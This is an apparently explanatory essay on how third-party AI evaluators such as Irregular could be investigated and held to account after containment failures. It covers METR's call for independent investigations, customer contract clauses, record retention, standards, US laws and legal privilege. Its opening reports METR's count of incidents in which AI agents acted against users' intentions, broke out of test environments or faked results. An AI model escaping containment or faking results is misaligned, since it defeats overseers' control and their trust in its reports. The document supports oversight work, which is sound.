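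The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. For the worst cases, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, run the models involved and analyse their training data. An investigator at Irregular would need training data less than network settings, change records and interviews with the engineers. The model developers might hold the full transcripts, so the investigator might need consent from more than one company.

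Arnold and Llerena, writing in Common Dreams, argue that investigators shouldn't need consent. They propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. This would give investigators access but wouldn't fix the shortage of investigators. It might also take years to set up, whereas an evaluator's customers can act now.

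### What customers can demand

A developer that hires an evaluator usually has a right to hear about incidents in its own tests. The commentary in SC Media argues that this right is too narrow, because several customers may share a faulty environment. It proposes that the evaluator also notify everyone whose runs used a defective configuration, even if it found the defect in another customer's test.

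That duty depends on dated run records, which the commentary also recommends. These should include the list of targets, the model's safeguards and a reference to the stored evidence. The commentary would also give customers a right to retrospective mapping, which means that if a configuration turns out to be unsafe, the evaluator must check whether the customer's past runs used it and report the result. Without this right, a customer may find that the logs have expired or that nobody recorded which jobs adopted a change.

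The Irregular case suggests how long evaluators should keep records. About six months passed between the first known break-in, in January, and Anthropic's discovery of the open connection in July. An evaluator that deleted records after 90 days would have lost the earliest evidence before anyone looked for it. Two years would be a safer minimum. The settings and version numbers for thousands of runs take up very little space compared with the transcripts.

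Large developers could probably get most of this by asking. The clause would help smaller customers more, since they can't count on a call from the evaluator's founders. It wouldn't help outsiders, who signed no contract and whose interests may differ from the customer's. For example, a developer about to release a model might prefer that nobody heard of an incident. A better contract would forbid either party from delaying a warning to affected outsiders for commercial reasons.

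Customers could also ask for the internal team's measurements, and for an external exercise at fixed intervals like the one the EU requires of banks. Anthropic already requires outside evaluators to follow certain technical practices, so also requiring a quarterly figure for assumptions tested would be a small step.

### Standards and audit laws

An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and the ones written so far for AI evaluations mostly don't address containment. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) names two that its staff contributed to. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. STREAM covers what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations were rigorous, and at that time it focused on chemical and biological weapons. Neither description mentions containment, so a firm could do well on both while running its tests in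 an environment with an open route to the internet.

The British government may eventually fill the gap. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to develop practices with industry that could later inform formal standards, though AISI says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. The American and Australian guidance on test environments is closer to what an auditor of Irregular would need, but it is only advisory.

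New American state laws appear to apply only to developers. A January guide for laboratory staff by Kodama, Chen and Xu, included in METR's notes, describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as covering companies that develop the most advanced models. Irregular tests such models but doesn't train them, so it would not be covered. The laws can still affect it through its customers. For example, California requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used third-party evaluators, and an auditor could reasonably ask how the developer checks its suppliers' test networks.

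The California law might not have revealed the 2026 break-ins either. It requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and no one has reported an injury from these incidents. Developers would not have to report stolen credentials or a deleted account under that rule, although computer misuse and data protection laws might apply. The Record could not establish whether Irregular or its customers had told any regulator.

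A federal proposal might affect evaluators less directly. According to a news report posted by Rep. Lieu's office, six members of the House of Representatives have proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. Developers would have to submit to the audits, but firms like Irregular are obvious candidates to conduct them, and the department could make sound containment a condition of accreditation. An evaluator that lost its accreditation would lose business, which is a stronger incentive than any in the current guidance.

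### Openness, security and legal privilege

Irregular has good reasons not to publish everything its internal team finds. A description of an unfixed gap could help an attacker, or a model that reads it in training or on the web. Irregular also holds its customers' secrets. These reasons justify withholding technical details of live weaknesses, and may justify withholding details of fixed ones for a while if other firms use the same software. Irregular could still publish the number of incidents, the dates of deadlines and the share of assumptions tested, since none of these reasons applies to them. It could share the technical details with customers and an outside reviewer immediately, and with the public after the fix.

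Lawyers may raise the harder objection that a court could order a company to hand over its red team's records. Panellists at the 2026 RSAC security conference gave this warning, according to TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law*. Kip Boyle, a security consultant, said that a finding the company chose not to fix could become damning evidence against it. The obvious example is a note in which an executive accepts a risk so that a run can go ahead. The note ensures that someone answers the red team, but an injured third party's lawyer could use it to show that the company knew about the risk.

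Some companies try to protect such records with attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential requests for legal advice out of court. The panellists said copying a lawyer on emails isn't enough and that claiming privilege after the testing looks like concealment. Privilege protects communications but not the facts behind them, so a network setting remains open to discovery even if lawyers discussed it. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. The court thought the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway, and the bank had shared the actual report with regulators and its auditor.

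An evaluator that ran its whole red team through lawyers would therefore gain uncertain protection and face serious drawbacks. Showing a privileged report to a customer or an outside reviewer can forfeit the privilege, so the lawyers would always have a reason to keep findings internal. Engineers might also learn of faults late or in vague terms. It makes more sense to document routine tests and fixes in ordinary business records, and to ask lawyers separately about liability when something has gone wrong.

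Ordinary records can also help in court. The same panellists said that documented tests and fixes put a company in a much better position to show that it took reasonable care. A firm is in most danger when it records its faults and leaves them open, and it can reduce that danger by fixing them faster. American law also gives air safety investigators a protection that AI evaluators lack. It keeps the safety board's conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits for damages but allows its factual findings in. A similar rule for AI incidents would make candour less risky for evaluators while still giving injured outsiders the facts they need to sue.
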